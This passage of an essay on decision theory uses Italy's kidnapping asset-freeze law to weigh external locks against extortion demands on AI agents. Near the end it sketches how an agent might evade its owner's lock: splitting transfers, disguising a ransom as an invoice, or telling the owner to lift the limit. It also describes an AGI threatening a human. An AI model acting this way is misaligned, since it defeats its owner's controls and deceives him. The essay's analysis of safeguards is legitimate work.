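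*Nuove norme in tema di sequestro di persona con estorsione* (Fumagalli Carulli, 1996), a bill to amend the law, set out the existing law's main terms. The freeze was mandatory for the victim's spouse and for relatives and in-laws who lived with the victim, and optional for those who lived elsewhere. The law punished people who paid, voided sales of assets meant to raise the ransom, and restricted insurance against kidnapping. Withholding information that could identify the kidnappers carried up to three years in prison. Magistrates could authorise a payment only to catch the gang. Fumagalli Carulli described the aim as removing the victim's value as something to exchange.

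Most of the fall in Italian kidnappings came before the law. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* (1997) gives official figures of 631 people kidnapped between 1969 and 1991 and 38 since then, a fall from almost 30 a year to about six, but the earlier period includes the peak. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) count 688 kidnappings in Italy by the Calabrian mafia and other gangs between 1968 and 2012. Of these, 511 took place between 1974 and 1984, an average of 46 a year. The average for 1985 to 1994 was about ten. They conclude that the law "in itself explains little".

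Nieddu and colleagues, who wanted to keep the freeze, also denied that the hard line alone explained the fall in kidnappings and ransoms. They thought it had strengthened an existing trend, on the evidence that the decline roughly coincided with the law. The whole country adopted the law at once, so there is no region without it to compare with. The law may have hastened the end of kidnapping, but the figures give little reason to credit it with most of the decline.

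Several other things changed at about the same time:

- The drugs trade offered gangs more money at less risk, though Barbieri and Mete think this explains only part of the decline.
- Television made kidnapping a political issue. The mother of Cesare Casella, a hostage from Pavia, appeared in chains in a Calabrian square, and the governing parties feared losing votes.
- The authorities became harsher. Security forces killed all four members of a gang at Luino before it could carry out a kidnapping, and convicted kidnappers lost prison privileges unless they cooperated.
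- The kidnappings had become the work of a few families in one part of Calabria, which were more efficient but easier for investigators to track.

Italy also changed its penalties for kidnapping over the period. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that more hostages died after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, bringing it closer to the penalty for murder. The death rate fell when Italy later raised the penalty for murdering hostages.

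Some families got round the freeze by not reporting the kidnapping, and others by raising the money through friends or using secret go-betweens. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reports the case of Giuseppe Soffiantini, a businessman whose kidnappers held him for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. They demanded 10 billion lire and received five billion despite the law.

Officials may have evaded it too. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransom payments continued after 1991. To them, the Interior Ministry also seems to have kept up undercover contacts with the gangs, even while state spokespeople were announcing a ban on such contacts. In a 1998 debate in Italy's lower house of parliament, a speaker accused the state of imposing the freeze while striking its own bargains with criminals.

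The law seems to have changed how long kidnappings lasted. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the hostage survived. After 1991 the cases split into two groups, one lasting a few days or less and the other about 200 days on average. Families could pay if they settled before the authorities acted, but otherwise they needed months to collect the money in secret.

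The statistical evidence for this is weak. In a model that allowed for a long-term rise in the length of kidnappings, a captivity after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day as one before it. A model without that trend showed no clear effect. Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law, and the data omit kidnappings that families settled without telling the police.

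Longer captivity hurt hostages, but Nieddu and colleagues pointed out that it also exposed the gangs, whose members tended to quarrel and make mistakes after about six months. The freeze also gave negotiators an argument for a lower ransom, so even a freeze that doesn't block every payment may deter some threats. If an owner has locked his accounts but could still raise $40 million from friends to stop the virus, the researcher would need a 79% chance of payment to profit from releasing it, instead of 60%.

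Fumagalli Carulli objected that the law cut the link between the family and the kidnappers. Negotiations had often led gangs into errors that let the police arrest them quickly, whereas the secrecy the law imposed on families helped the kidnappers. She proposed keeping the freeze only as a penalty for people who hid information from the police.

Enforcing the freeze meant treating families as opponents. Tito Melis, whose daughter Silvia was a hostage in Sardinia, complained in 1997 that the police watched him more closely than they watched the kidnappers. The police kept a caravan outside his house, filmed his movements and monitored his calls. Protests by such families reached parliament, where a senator proposed making ransoms legal again.

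Binding is weak when the people it binds still want to pay. The freeze cut off one source of money, but the family still had a reason to look for others, and now they also had a reason to hide what they were doing from the police. Kidnappers cared only whether the money would arrive, not whether paying was legal. The owner of an AI agent would be in the family's position if a threatener held something he cared about.

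### What a visible lock is worth

An updateless agent has already decided to refuse when refusing is the better policy, so external binding doesn't change what it does when the demand arrives. Binding can still help by showing the threatener what the agent will do.

In the virus example, an agent that refuses to pay loses $150 million whenever the researcher mistakes it for a payer. If he predicts correctly with probability 0.7, its average loss is $45 million. If a public lock on the account raises his accuracy to 0.95, the average loss falls to $7.5 million, so the lock is worth up to $37.5 million before its costs. An updateless agent should buy the lock if it can do so for less, because buying it is part of the policy that looks best in advance.

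The lock's value depends on how well the threatener could read the agent without it. The table assumes that a locked agent loses $7.5 million on average, whatever the researcher's accuracy, and that an unlocked agent follows whichever policy is better at that accuracy.

| Accuracy without the lock | Better policy without the lock | Average loss without the lock ($ million) | Value of the lock ($ million) |
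|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pay | 50 | 42.5 |
| 0.6 | Either | 60 | 52.5 |
| 0.7 | Refuse | 45 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | Refuse | 15 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | Refuse | 7.5 | 0 |

The lock helps most around the break-even accuracy, where the agent does badly whichever policy it chooses. It adds nothing against a researcher who can read the agent's refusal as reliably as he could read a lock. In that case, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that FDT agents don't need binding precommitments.

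A CDT agent gains more from the lock. If it would pay on demand, it loses $70 million on average at an accuracy of 0.7, and the lock saves it $62.5 million of that. An inner policy of refusal would have saved $25 million. The other $37.5 million comes from the lock being easier to read than an inner policy.

A secret lock has no such value. At an accuracy of 0.7, an updateless agent would refuse anyway, so the lock changes nothing. At 0.5, the lock forces the agent to refuse when paying is the better policy, which raises the average loss from $50 million to $75 million.

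The $37.5 million is the saving each time a researcher considers targeting the agent. If the owner expects this to happen once in a hundred years, the lock is worth about $375,000 a year to him, and even modest costs could outweigh that.

### What rigidity costs

The lock's most common drawback is that it stops payments the owner wants to make. The agent in the virus example trades on the stock market, and its broker may demand extra collateral within a day. If a two-day delay on large transfers made the agent miss one such demand a year, and each miss cost $2 million, the lock would cost over five times as much as it saved. Allowing transfers only to approved recipients would be cheaper, because the list could include the broker without including the researcher. This fails if the researcher has an accomplice on the list.

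A lock also prevents the agent from conceding when the threatened harm is catastrophic. Suppose the virus would cost the agent $2 billion while the demand stays at $100 million. If the researcher's accuracy is 0.7, an unlocked agent should pay, losing $70 million on average. With the lock, the researcher misreads the agent only 5% of the time, but each misreading costs the agent $2 billion, so it loses $100 million on average. In this example, the lock leaves the agent worse off once the threatened harm exceeds $1.4 billion.

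An owner could allow exceptions for extreme cases, as Nieddu and colleagues proposed for Italy. Under their bill, a judge could release frozen money if refusing put the hostage's life in concrete danger, but not if the kidnappers had injured the hostage after the abduction. That condition would have removed the reward for cutting off an ear. But any kidnapper can threaten a life, so the exception would have encouraged gangs to threaten to kill their hostages. Likewise, if an agent's lock opened for any harm above $1.4 billion, extortionists would threaten harms above that amount. A lock that opens at random, with a probability low enough to keep the threat unprofitable, avoids this problem only if the owner can estimate the threatener's payoffs.

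The loss of flexibility matters less when paying doesn't reliably end the harm. Casella's family paid one billion lire in 1988, and the kidnappers treated it as a first instalment. He escaped after 743 days as a hostage. According to The Irish Times, 93 hostages had died in captivity since 1969, and kidnappers had received a ransom for 47 of them. After the virus is out, paying $100 million is the smaller loss only if it stops the virus more than two-thirds of the time.

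Binding can also redirect a threat. A researcher who can't get money from the agent may turn to its owner, or ask the agent for something the lock doesn't cover, such as passwords, customer records or a copy of its code. In the story by Miller and colleagues, the AGI fears that a blackmailer would make it change its goals, a demand it could meet without touching any bank account. The kind of contract Ciliberto and colleagues propose could cover some of these actions, but only those the owner thought of when writing it.

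The last drawback affects everyone, because a device that makes refusals credible can also make threats credible. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that threatens to punish a woman called Alice if she mistreats it. She ignores the threat because punishing her would waste resources. If the AGI visibly changes its values so that it would hate to break its word, she has to take the threat seriously. Schwarz likewise notes that being able to bind themselves might help agents who suffer because they can't make credible threats, as well as those who can't give credible assurances.

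The technology that lets strangers verify each other's programs can help owners prove that their agents will refuse to pay, but it can also help threateners prove that they will carry out their threats. A single owner who locks his account contributes little to this danger. A certification service could approve programs that refuse to pay and reject programs that do harm when someone else refuses, though a threatener might still disguise his program or find a less careful service. Whether the technology favours targets depends on whether more owners use it to refuse than threateners use it to commit to their threats, and nobody yet has data on this.

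### Combining a policy with a lock

An inner policy and an external lock make up for each other's weaknesses. The lock makes the refusal visible, and it still works if a message persuades the agent to pay, as can happen with current language models. The policy covers concessions that the lock doesn't, such as handing over passwords, and keeps the agent from undermining the lock.

Like the Italian families, a CDT agent behind a lock has a reason to look for ways around it. If the lock limits each transfer to $1 million, the agent can send the researcher a hundred transfers. It can also borrow from another agent, describe the ransom as an invoice, or tell the owner that he needs to lift the limit for an urgent deal. An agent whose policy is to refuse has no reason to try any of this.

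An updateless policy and an external lock together can deter threateners that neither would deter alone. Suppose a threatener demands $100 million and would lose only $1 million if refused, so he expects to profit if the chance of payment is above about 1%. If the policy fails 3% of the time, and an agent trying to pay gets around the lock 10% of the time, either safeguard alone leaves the threat profitable, but together they reduce the chance of payment to 0.3%.

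| Protection | Chance of payment | Threatener's average gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without a lock | 3% | +2.0 |
| Lock on an agent that always tries to pay | 10% | +9.1 |
| Policy and lock together | 0.3% | −0.7 |

The last row assumes that the agent and the lock fail independently, which may be too optimistic. A message forged in the owner's name could convince both the agent and a second approver. If the lock failed in half the cases where the agent gave in, the chance of payment would be 1.5% and the threatener would gain about $0.5 million on average. The second approver should therefore rely on different information than the agent does, for instance by phoning the owner on a known number.

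The owner could put the money beyond his own reach as well by giving control of the lock to a third party who loses nothing in a crash, and by requiring a waiting period longer than any likely deadline before anyone can change the rules. The lock answers Fumagalli Carulli's complaint because the agent, or a negotiator without access to the money, can keep talking to the threatener and pass every message to the police while payment is blocked.

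Updateless reasoning and external binding conflict when the agent's own policy is to pay. An updateless agent pays a mass extortionist who never examines his targets if most of the other targets pay and too few will refuse alongside it. If a lock prevents the payment, the agent has as much reason to look for a way round it as any Italian family had. The owner can either open the lock for such cases, which invites other threateners to pose as mass extortionists, or train the agent never to evade the lock, whatever it thinks of the demand, and accept that each such threat will then cost $150 million instead of $100 million.
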